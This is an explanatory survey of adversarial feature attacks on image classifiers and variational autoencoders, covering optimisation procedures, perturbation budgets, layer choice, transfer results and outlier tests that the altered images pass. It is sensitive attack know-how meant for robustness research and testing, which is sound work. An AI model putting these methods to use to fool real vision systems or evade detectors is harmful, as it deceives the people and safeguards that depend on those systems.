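# Attacks on the internal representations of neural networks and on variational autoencoders

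## Background: representations, variational autoencoders and adversarial images

A neural network that classifies photographs converts an image's pixels into a series of long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Each list is an internal representation of the image, and many researchers call its entries features. A feature attack is a small change to an image, found by optimisation, that alters one of these representations, usually to match that of another image. If the attack succeeds, a person looking at the altered image doesn't notice the change.

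Sabour, Cao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car and a dog in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016, first posted in November 2015). They took a photograph of a car from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and adjusted its pixels slightly, using a picture of a dog named Max as the guide. The result still looks like the same car, but it produces a pattern of activity inside the network almost identical to the one that Max produces. They conclude that every natural image has another close to it that the network represents almost as it represents a very different picture. A finite set of trials cannot establish this for every image, and their supplement lists hand-drawn characters among the images on which the method did not always work well.

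*Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) soon extended the idea to autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from that code. The attack alters an input image so that its code resembles the code of another picture, and the model then rebuilds something close to that other picture.

### Layers and representations

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and the vector of all its activations for an image is the image's representation at that layer.

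Sabour and colleagues concentrated on the classifier CaffeNet, whose layers vary widely in size. Its input is an image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. The second convolutional layer, which computes sums over small patches of its input, produces 186,624 activations. The fifth pooling layer, which condenses neighbouring activations, produces 9,216. The seventh layer, FC7, produces 4,096. FC stands for "fully connected", because each unit in the layer connects to every unit in the layer before.

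*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) studied what information about an image survives at each layer by searching for natural-looking images that produce the same representation at that layer. Several layers kept photographically accurate information about the image, while deeper ones became less sensitive to differences in geometry and lighting. Some loss of this kind is useful. A representation that stays the same when the lighting changes must have lost information about the lighting, so different images can share a representation even in a network that works properly. The car and the dog are troubling because a person would see no similarity between them.

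Hand-designed representations share this weakness with learned networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that Tatu and colleagues could make any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image structure, by adding suitable noise. They suggest that this is consistent with the accurate reconstructions because such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. If so, the problem is unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker can still compute the noise deliberately.

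Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that computer vision often uses the distance between two images' features to approximate how different the images look to people. If an invisible change to an image can greatly change its features, this approximation fails, and any search or comparison that relies on it may fail too.

### Measuring the change and describing the attacker

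An attack needs a definition of "small". Write the original image as $x$, a vector of $n$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the change as $r$, so that the altered image is $x + r$. Two measures of $r$ recur throughout this literature:

- The L2 norm, $\lVert r\rVert_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_n^2}$, is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm, $\lVert r\rVert_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$, is the largest change to any single value.

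The perturbation budget is the largest change that the tester allows, measured in a stated norm. Sabour and colleagues usually allowed each colour value to move by up to 10 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is an L-infinity budget of about 0.039. The norm matters as much as the number. If all of 10,000 pixels move by 0.039, the L-infinity norm is 0.039 and the L2 norm is 3.9. An L2 budget of 3.9 would permit that change, but it would also let an attacker turn fifteen pixels from black to white while changing nothing else, which anybody would see. Sabour and colleagues preferred the L-infinity norm to L2 partly because it limits the change to each pixel, but acknowledged that neither is the best available model of human vision.

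A sensible budget also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with a budget of 0.007, which, in the units of that network's input, corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they used 0.25. They justified this larger budget by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits easily.

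Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast a chosen output changes as each pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) consider the black-box case more realistic and the white-box case the right one for measuring worst-case performance. Someone testing a model before release normally has the weights needed for a white-box attack.

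Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack seeks one chosen result, such as making a classifier label every face as George Clooney's, an example from Wiyatno and colleagues. An untargeted attack succeeds with any large departure from the correct result. This is easier to achieve, but sometimes trivial. For example, ImageNet has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and an attack that swaps one for the other achieves little. When the aim is to make one image imitate another, the image being altered is the source image and the image to be imitated is the target image, which Sabour and colleagues call the guide.

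### The label attack

Feature attacks grew out of an earlier attack on classifiers' answers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search for a misleading image as an optimisation problem. Choose a wrong label $t$, then solve

$$\min_r \; c\,\lVert r\rVert_2 + \text{loss}(x + r,\, t) \quad \text{with every entry of } x + r \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

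The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is low when the network confidently assigns the label $t$ to the image. Minimising it therefore moves the image towards being misclassified as $t$. The first term limits this movement because it grows with the size of the change, and the constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The condition on $x + r$ keeps every pixel within the valid range for an image.

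The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. Szegedy and colleagues started from a correctly classified image and used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They repeated the search with different values of $c$ to get the smallest change they could find that still produced the wrong label. Changes too small for people to see misled AlexNet, one of the leading image classifiers of the time.

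Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed budget and the long search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, y)),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this one step made a network of the maxout type misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A feature attack keeps the machinery of the label attack and changes the objective, substituting a distance between internal representations for the loss on a label.

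### Why tiny changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why changes too small to see can have a large effect. It begins with a simple model, a weighted sum of the pixels, $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$.

Suppose that the image has 10,000 pixels, that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each pixel by 0.039. The attacker raises each pixel whose weight is positive and lowers each pixel whose weight is negative. Every pixel then contributes $0.01 \times 0.039 = 0.00039$ in the same direction, and the sum rises by $10{,}000 \times 0.00039 = 3.9$. If a coin toss decides the direction at each pixel instead, the contributions have the same size but mostly cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is only $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.00039 = 0.039$. The attacker's shift is 100 times the typical random shift, although both altered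 images are the same distance from the original in either norm.

The factor of a hundred is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image and does not depend on the size of the weights. Suppose the sum is the score of a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve. A score of −2 corresponds to a probability of 12%. The aligned change raises the score by 3.9, to 1.9, and the probability to 87%, while the random change typically moves the probability by less than half a percentage point.

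Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under a budget of 0.25. They also found that training on random noise gave almost no protection. A maxout network trained on images in which every pixel was randomly changed by the full budget still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images. Training on adversarial images reduced that rate to 17.9%. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence that it will withstand adversarial changes.

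The arithmetic above describes only the linear case. A deep network is made of many linear pieces that meet at boundaries, and the sum applies exactly only while the image stays on one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crosses many pieces, and significantly more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This undermines the assumption that the network is linear around the image, but the arithmetic is still a reason why many small coordinated changes can have a large effect. Sabour and colleagues tested the linear explanation separately for feature attacks, and their results also counted against it.

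### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an image to a much shorter vector called the latent code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an image called the reconstruction. Training needs no labels because the correct output is the input itself. In the plain version, the loss can be the L2 distance between the input and the reconstruction. The models that Tabacof and colleagues trained on MNIST compressed each 784-pixel digit into 20 latent numbers, and the decoder had to reconstruct the digit from those numbers alone.

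The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, makes the code a matter of probability. For each image $x$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate $j$ of the code (the variance is $\sigma_j^2$). Together these define a bell-shaped cloud of possible codes, written $q(z|x)$. The model draws one code from the cloud by taking a random number $\epsilon_j$ from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and computing

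$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j.$$

Each coordinate of the code is sampled as $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$. The randomness comes only from $\epsilon_j$, which is drawn outside the network, so gradients can flow through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ during training. An attacker can later compute gradients through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to find how each pixel affects the code. The decoder receives $z$ and outputs a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$, whose mean serves as the reconstruction.

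Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, averages over codes drawn from the cloud and is small when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. For a decoder with normally distributed pixels of fixed variance, it amounts to squared error. The second term compares the cloud with the prior $p(z)$, a fixed distribution over codes, usually the standard normal. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, and minimising the loss then maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. Other values give the β-VAE.

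KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Draw many samples from the first distribution, ask for each one how much more probable it is under the first than under the second, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The answer is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because exchanging the two distributions generally changes the answer. For the VAE's comparison with a standard normal prior, Kingma and Welling derive an exact formula, in which each coordinate of the code contributes

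$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The KL term is 0 for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean to 2 raises the term to 2, and also narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to about 3.8. The term therefore penalises the encoder for placing an image's distribution of codes far from the centre and for making it narrow, which are the two ways of keeping different images' codes apart. The reconstruction term favours this separation, because the decoder can rebuild an image accurately only if its codes do not overlap with those of other images.

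The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the KL term affects training. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the average KL term into two parts, one of which is the information that the code carries about the image. Raising $\beta$ above 1 therefore penalizes that information directly and makes reconstructions worse. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes this loss of fidelity to the limited capacity of the latent bottleneck. In return, researchers hope to get a code whose separate coordinates track separate properties of the image. The conflict between the reconstruction and KL terms is visible in the training curves that *L-VAE* (2025) presents, where the KL term of an ordinary VAE rises during training, and setting $\beta$ to 2 limits the rise but does not reverse it.

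### From a flipped label to a changed image

A classifier chooses one label from a finite list. An attack may shift its internal scores gradually, but the top label changes at a definite point, so a tester can measure the percentage of images whose label changed. Szegedy and colleagues needed this definite criterion for success to search for the smallest successful change.

Tabacof and colleagues observe that an autoencoder outputs an image rather than a class, so an attack on it can't be judged by whether the class changes. A handwritten 3 under attack might be reconstructed as a clean 8, a 3 with its left side half closed, or a grey smear. The 8 looks like a success for a targeted attack and the smear like a success for an untargeted one, but it is unclear whether the half-closed 3 counts as a success. Judging the result is harder still because a VAE reconstructs even an unaltered image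 imperfectly and, because of the random draw, slightly differently each time. Since they had no change of class to search for, Tabacof and colleagues ran each attack at a hundred different settings of the penalty on the change to the input, instead of looking for one best setting.

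## Making one image imitate another inside a network

Because Sabour and colleagues attacked classifiers, they could check both how close the altered image's representation came to the target's and whether the network gave the altered image the target's label. Only the first check applies to autoencoders.

### The procedure

The tester chooses a source image $x_s$, a target image $x_t$ and a layer $k$. Write $\phi_k(x)$ for the network's representation of an image $x$ at that layer. The attack looks for the image

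$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_x \lVert \phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x_t)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_s\rVert_\infty < \delta.$$

The quantity to minimise is the squared Euclidean distance between two representations, and the condition keeps every colour value within $\delta$ of its value in the source image. In practice, the search runs like this:

1. Pass the target image through the network once and store its representation at layer $k$, which stays fixed from then on.
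2. Pass the current image, initially the source, through the network and compute its squared distance from the stored representation.
3. Compute the gradient of that squared distance with respect to every pixel value.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the distance, keeping each value inside its permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance stops falling or the search reaches a set number of iterations.

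The gradient in step 3 has a simple form. Let $J_k(x)$ be a table of derivatives whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which activation $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ changes. Then

$$\nabla_x \lVert \phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x_t)\rVert_2^2 = 2\,J_k(x)^{\top}\big(\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x_t)\big).$$

The bracket on the right lists how far each activation still is from its target value, and multiplying by the table converts those errors into the direction in which to change each pixel. For FC7 of CaffeNet, the table would have 4,096 rows and 154,587 columns, or about 633 million entries. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, computes the product without writing out the table. The calculation doesn't use labels or the layers above $k$.

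For step 4, Sabour and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS that accepts box constraints. L-BFGS uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the objective curves, so it can usually choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraints keep each pixel value within an interval. If $\delta$ is 10, a value of 120 in the source image can end up anywhere between 110 and 130, while a value of 250 must stay between 240 and 255 because 255 is the maximum.

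A feature attack gradually reduces the distance between two images' internal representations, so it has no clear point of success like the flipped label in a label attack. Researchers can avoid defining one by fixing the perturbation budget and measuring how far the distance falls.

### Choosing the layer and the budget

The examples shown by Sabour and colleagues target three layers of CaffeNet, in order from input to output: the third convolutional layer (conv 3), the fifth pooling layer (pool 5) and FC7. In such a network, everything above a layer depends on the image only through that layer's activations, so two images with exactly the same representation at conv 3 would also match at pool 5 and FC7 and get the same label. But two images that match at FC7 can differ greatly at conv 3, so matching an early layer is harder.

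Sabour and colleagues found that their default budget of $\delta = 10$ worked for most images across several networks and different intermediate layers, and they raised it only for layers near the input. Their illustrated examples use 5 for FC7, 10 for pool 5 and 15 for conv 3.

A larger budget makes the distortion easier to see. In principle, it could also let the attack work by adding a faint copy of the target image to the source. Blending 96% of the source with 4% of the target changes no colour value by more than about 10 steps, which is within the default budget. A network that responded to such a copy would be oversensitive, but it would be responding to something that was in the picture. Sabour and colleagues looked for such copies and found no natural image in which the target was perceptible, and little recognisable structure in the difference between the altered image and its source.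 They relied on their own inspection, which is weaker evidence than a test with independent viewers, but a visible copy would have been hard to miss in the difference images.

The tester must also choose which images to pair. Sabour and colleagues chose most of theirs at random. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues picked a target class at random, then searched a small library of that class's images for the one whose representation was furthest from the source's. Results from the two rules aren't directly comparable, because the second makes the starting distance as large as the library allows.

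### Why the search takes many steps

The fast gradient sign method changes an image in one step, and the same shortcut is available for features. The tester computes the gradient of the squared distance at the source image and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that reduces it:

$$x' = x_s - \delta \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \lVert \phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x_t)\rVert_2^2\big)\Big|_{x = x_s}.$$

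This requires computing only one gradient, whereas Sabour and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations in one set of experiments. They also tried the one-step version, but its representations fitted in less well among those of natural images similar to the target.

A related experiment replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and minimised the distance to the target under the same budget. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the target, while the full search, given a large enough budget, reached 50% or less at conv 2 and the later layers plotted. This suggests that one step is not enough because the gradient at the source image doesn't contain enough information to reach the target.

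Part of the reason may be that some units output zero. CaffeNet replaces negative values with zero, so a unit whose input is well below zero has a gradient of zero. If the target image activates a unit that the source image leaves at zero, the first gradient contains no information about how to switch that unit on. Later gradients can adjust the unit only after other changes to the image have switched it on.

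Inkawhich and colleagues describe the original L-BFGS attack as computationally demanding and use ten steps, which falls between single-step attacks and those that take several hundred. At each step they scale the new gradient to a standard size and add it to a running total, called the momentum, which smooths out erratic gradients. They then move every pixel up or down by a tenth of the budget, according to the sign of the total for that pixel. Ten such moves can't exceed the budget, so the size of the change needs no separate check.

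The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks for testing models, includes both styles of search. Its NumPy version of the feature attack uses L-BFGS-B. Its PyTorch and TensorFlow versions default to projected gradient descent, which takes a small step along the gradient, moves any pixel outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats, for 100 iterations by default.

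Testers should check two of the library's settings. The default layer is −1, which in Python usually means the last item in a list, so anyone who wants to attack an internal layer has to specify it. The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions also accept a different optimiser, such as Adam, but then the budget becomes a penalty instead of a strict limit. The default weight of that penalty is 0, so changing the optimiser without also changing the weight in effect removes the budget. It is worth measuring the largest pixel change after every run, as the library's worked example, *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch*, does.

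### How close the representations came

Raw distances mean little on their own, because each layer has its own number of units and its own typical activation sizes. Sabour and colleagues therefore divided the distance that remained after the attack by the distance at the start:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert \phi_k(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi_k(x_t)\rVert_2}{\lVert \phi_k(x_s) - \phi_k(x_t)\rVert_2}.$$

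Suppose a layer had only two units, and the source image produced the activations (1, 4) and the target image (5, 1). The distance between them is 5. If the attack changes the source's activations to (4.6, 1.3), the remaining distance is 0.5, and the ratio of remaining to original distance is 0.1. The ratio would be 1 if the attack achieved nothing and 0 if the imitation were perfect.

When the ratio is below 0.5, the altered image's representation must be closer to the target's than to the source's. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If the source and target are 100 units apart and the altered image is 12 units from the target, it must be at least 88 units from the source. At a ratio of 0.66, the altered image could still be nearer to the source, because it is 66 units from the target and could be as little as 34 units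 from the source.

The average ratios for the trained CaffeNet were as follows. Norm 2 is a smaller layer between conv 2 and conv 3.

| Layer | Activations | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv 2 | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm 2 | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At FC7, the default budget of $\delta = 10$ removes 88% of the distance on average, and half that budget removes 68%. Larger budgets can add little more. The results are much weaker at conv 2, where the default budget removes 34% of the distance and a budget of 25, which makes the distortion easier to see, removes 55%. Results varied modestly between pairs, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points at both layers for $\delta = 10$.

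The worst cases also show the gap between the layers. With a budget of 5, the search left the ratio at 0.8 or higher in only 0.1% of pairs at FC7, while the average ratio at conv 2 was 0.79.

A layer's depth fits these results better than its number of activations does. FC7 has far fewer activations to match, but Sabour and colleagues conclude that the relation between a layer's size and the distance reached isn't straightforward. Norm 2 has less than a quarter as many activations as conv 2, yet its ratios are almost identical. The attack also came closer to the target at conv 3, which has 64,896 activations, than at norm 2, which has 43,264. Depth may matter because a unit in an early layer responds to a small patch of the image, so the attack can coordinate changes to only a few pixels to move it, whereas it can use the whole image to move a unit in FC7. This explanation is plausible, but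 these measurements don't separate the effect of depth from other differences between the layers.

The FC7 experiments covered more than 20,000 pairs, and those on larger layers such as pool 5 covered 2,000, but all of them used the same 20 source images. The researchers chose 15 of these at random from ImageNet's training, validation and test sets and picked the other five by hand for variety. The target images for FC7 came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a given photograph can imitate almost any other at FC7, but weaker evidence that nearly every photograph can serve as the source.

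An altered image could be close to its target at FC7 simply because all images lie close together there. To rule this out, Sabour and colleagues compared each altered image's distance from its source with the average distance between two images of the source's class. With a budget of 10, the altered images still looked like their sources, but only 8% were closer to them at FC7 than that average.

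### Turning the representations back into images

Sabour and colleagues used the inversion method of Mahendran and Vedaldi to see what an altered representation contains, which a ratio doesn't show. The method searches for a natural-looking image with a given representation. They took a source image, a target image and three altered versions of the source, one optimised at each of conv 3, pool 5 and FC7, and inverted the representations of all five images at each of those layers.

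The results depended on which layer the attack targeted. For the image optimised at FC7, the inversions from lower layers looked more like the source, while the inversion from FC7 looked like the target. The early layers thus still represented a picture close to the one a person sees, and the imitation appeared in later layers, almost always starting at the targeted layer. When the attack targeted conv 3, the inversion from that layer was a mixture of the two pictures, which fits the larger distances that remain at early layers.

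Most units at FC7 and pool 5 output zero for any given image, and the pattern of active units in the altered image also resembled the target's much more closely than the source's. By contrast, *FDA* (2019) used inversion to show that the features retain much of the clean image's information after a label attack.

Inversion makes an attack's effect visible but measures it poorly, because the method favours natural-looking pictures and may make a strange representation look more ordinary than it is. Sabour and colleagues also show inversions for only a handful of pairs. A tester can use such pictures to check that a low ratio corresponds to a recognisable imitation, but the ratio is better for comparing models.

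### The labels that followed

The attack doesn't use labels, but it usually changed the label the network assigned. Sabour and colleagues tested it on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, optimising at FC7 of CaffeNet with a budget of 10. The network never gave an altered image the label of its source, and in 95% of cases it gave it the label of the target. The pattern was the same whether or not the source images came from the network's training data.

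They repeated the test on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, all trained on ImageNet, and on two networks trained to recognise scenes, one of which also learned 977 ImageNet classes. The target's label appeared in 97% to 100% of cases. With 100 pairs per network, the difference between 95% and 97% could easily be due to chance.

These networks are early image classifiers from 2012 to 2015. The method carries over to later networks, but the ratios and percentages may not.

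The high rate of agreement is not very surprising, because CaffeNet computes its class scores from FC7 alone, with one more layer of weighted sums. An exact match at FC7 would force the labels to agree, and a ratio of 0.12 is close to a match. It is more surprising that such a small change to the pixels can produce so close a match. For a tester, the label test mainly confirms that the remaining distance at FC7 is too small to change the label.

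### Whether other networks are fooled

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can compute an altered image on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it misleads the intended model too. Sabour and colleagues tested transfer with the same 100 pairs. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but they usually didn't choose the target's label, so the method mostly failed as a targeted attack on those networks.

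The 54% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because classifiers of that period also made many mistakes on unaltered photographs. Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on images that both networks classified correctly before the attack.

Their results also show that minimising a distance between representations doesn't necessarily lead to weak transfer. They used essentially the same objective with their ten momentum steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They computed the altered images on a DenseNet-121 and tested them on a ResNet-50, both deeper and more recent designs. With a budget of 0.07, or about 18 steps out of 255, the ResNet-50 misclassified 91.42% of the images, roughly the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The attack also outperformed a momentum-based label attack that won a 2017 competition, by 32.6% in how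 often the second network gave the target's label.

The two sets of experiments differ in more than the optimiser. Hitting a chosen label is easier with ten classes than with a thousand, and the ten-class experiments also allowed a budget nearly twice as large. Within their own experiments, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the choice of layer made a large difference. Success rose and fell with depth in a similar way on every network they tested the images on. An attacker could therefore look for a good layer using networks they control and expect that choice to work on others.

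*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) offers a reason why the layer matters: adversarial images tend to overfit the features of the network they were computed on, and strengthening the change at a well-chosen middle layer makes them transfer better to other networks. This fits the original feature attack, which spends hundreds of iterations matching the exact activations of one layer in one network. Poor transfer is no reassurance to someone testing a model whose weights they have, because they can run the test on the model itself.

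### Where the attack failed

Sabour and colleagues report that the method did not always work well on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters. It succeeded on LeNet, a small network, for some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In other cases they had to raise the budget until traces of the target became visible in the altered image, which defeats the purpose of the attack.

They suggest that the depth of the network, the size of the image patch that each unit responds to, or the kind of image may be responsible, and they leave the question to future work. The number of pixels may also matter. In the linear case, the advantage of coordinated changes over random ones grows with the square root of the number of input values, which is about 393 for CaffeNet's input and 28 for an MNIST digit. The linear approximation did badly in their own experiment, so this is only a rough guide, but the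 difference it predicts is in the right direction.

*Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch*, a later demonstration of the attack on MNIST, is consistent with the need for larger budgets on small images. It uses a limit of 35 out of 255 for projected gradient descent and 61 out of 255 for the version with Adam. Larger budgets are easier to justify for digits than for photographs. The CIFAR-10 results of Inkawhich and colleagues show that low resolution alone doesn't prevent a feature attack from changing a classifier's answers, at least with a budget of about 18.

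The other failure involved ordinary photographs. Sabour and colleagues took a CaffeNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a new task, using Flickr Style, a dataset for classifying the style of a photograph. When they attacked FC7, the search often stopped before getting close to the target, but it succeeded easily on FC8, the layer that holds the class scores.

They suggest that fine-tuning may have distorted the original representation to favour style, so that FC7 was no longer a good general description of an image and Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful objective. The success at FC8 supports part of this. FC8 depends on the image only through FC7, so small changes to the pixels must have moved FC7 far enough to reproduce the target's scores. But FC8 has only one number per style, and many different FC7 representations can produce the same scores.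 The failure at FC7 could therefore mean that no nearby image matched the target there, or that one existed and L-BFGS failed to find it. A tester who had attacked only FC7 could have concluded that fine-tuning had made the network robust, although its class scores were still easy to manipulate.

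## Testing how feature attacks differ from label attacks

An altered image's representation could be fairly close to the target's and still be abnormal, because it could combine the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's FC7 layer in a way that no real photograph does. A defender might catch such an outlier by comparing it with the representations of real images, but this won't expose an altered image whose representation lies among them. Sabour and colleagues applied four tests of this kind to feature attacks and two of them to label attacks.

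### Shared neighbours and ranks

The simplest test compares nearest neighbours. The tester finds the three real images whose representations lie closest to the target's, then the three closest to the altered image's. The tester leaves the target out of the second search because the attack has moved the altered image's representation towards it. If the target's neighbours are A, B and C and the altered image's are A, B and D, they share two.

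Ranks measure how isolated a representation is. The tester averages the representation's distance to its three nearest neighbours, then ranks that average against those of all training images in the same class. If the altered image were an outlier, it would usually rank as far more isolated than the target. A rank is easier to interpret than a raw distance, because the same distance can be small in a sparse part of the space and large in a crowded one.

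Sabour and colleagues ran both tests on 100 random pairs for each of six networks, with a budget of 10 steps out of 255. The last column gives the size of the median difference in rank between the altered image and the target, in percentile points.

| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% | 6.0 |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% | 5.6 |
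| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% | 3.3 |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% | 1.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% | 1.9 |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes | 91% | 100% | 1.2 |

A difference of 6 points is 60 places in a class of 1,000 images. The imitation was sometimes worse, and in the most extreme CaffeNet pair the ranks differed by 65 points.

These results follow partly from the success of the search. At FC7, the altered image was often the target's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than images in that class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. Two points that are far closer to each other than to anything else will nearly always have the same neighbours. The ratio of remaining to original distance compares the remaining distance only with the distance between two unrelated photographs. The tests also show that the remaining distance is small compared with distances in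 the target's own neighbourhood, but they give little information about the direction in which the altered image differs from the target.

### Likelihood and angles

Real images near the target vary more in some directions than in others, so the direction of the remaining error could reveal that the image was altered. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Probabilistic PCA fits a normal distribution to the points that is wide in those directions and equally narrow in all the others.

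Sabour and colleagues took the target's 20 nearest neighbours, fitted this model to 15 of them chosen at random, and moved its centre to the target. Write $t$ for the target's representation, $z$ for the one under test and $C$ for the fitted covariance matrix, which records how widely the model spreads in each direction. The log-likelihood of $z$ relative to that of the target is then

$$\Delta L(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z - t)^{\top} C^{-1} (z - t).$$

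The log-likelihood is 0 at the target and negative everywhere else. If the variance is 4 in a wide direction and 0.25 in a narrow one, moving one unit from the target lowers the log-likelihood by 0.125 in the wide direction and by 2 in the narrow one, which is sixteen times as much.

For comparison, the researchers also scored the five close neighbours left out of the fit and ten more distant ones, the 41st to the 50th. The model described the altered images well at both FC7 and pool 5. The results were similar whether the target came from the training set or the validation set, so memorisation of the training images doesn't explain them.

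Fifteen points can define at most fourteen directions of variation, which is very few in a layer with thousands of activations, and the real images may not follow a normal distribution at all. The angular consistency test avoids that assumption. It compares the directions from $z$ to the 15 reference points $x_i$ with the directions from the target to the same points:

$$\Omega(z, t) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \frac{\langle x_i - z,\; x_i - t\rangle}{\lVert x_i - z\rVert\,\lVert x_i - t\rVert}.$$

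Each term is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so the score is 1 if $z$ coincides with the target. For example, if the target is at (0, 0) and the only two reference points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the real images lie along a line. A point at (0, 3) scores only 0.32, because both reference points lie in similar directions when seen from that far off the line. A point at (0, 1) scores 0.71. The altered images again scored like natural neighbours, and Sabour and colleagues concluded that they are inliers.

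However, in the same example, a point at (0, 0.1) is off the line and still scores 0.995. The likelihood test has the same limitation, because a small enough departure from the target lowers the likelihood only slightly. Passing both tests therefore shows only that any departure is too small for them to detect, given how widely the real neighbours are spread. A natural photograph might still be unable to produce the altered image's representation, but a defender who relies on such tests couldn't tell.

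### Label attacks on the same tests

A label attack has no target image, so Sabour and colleagues compared each altered image with its nearest neighbour among the real images. After a feature attack, the altered image's rank closely followed its neighbour's. After a label attack, the two ranks were poorly correlated, and a normal distribution fitted around the neighbour described the altered image poorly. The label attack produced the wrong label without placing the image in a typical part of that class.

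Part of this difference may come from when the search stops. The label attack in this comparison, from Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so it tends to leave the image just across the boundary between two classes, where real images may be scarce. A label attack that made the largest allowed change might end up in a more typical region, but the comparison doesn't test this.

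A larger study also found that label attacks move the representation only part of the way toward the target class. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made 500,000 adversarial images by attacking AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, aiming each image at classes to which the networks assigned very low probability. At the last convolutional layer, the average distance from the altered image to real images of the target class was 73% to 80% of the usual distance between the original class and the target class, depending on the network. The altered images were also 7% to 34% further from real images of their original class than those images were from one another. These percentages aren't comparable with the ratios for feature attacks, because even a real image of the target class would lie some distance from the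 others.

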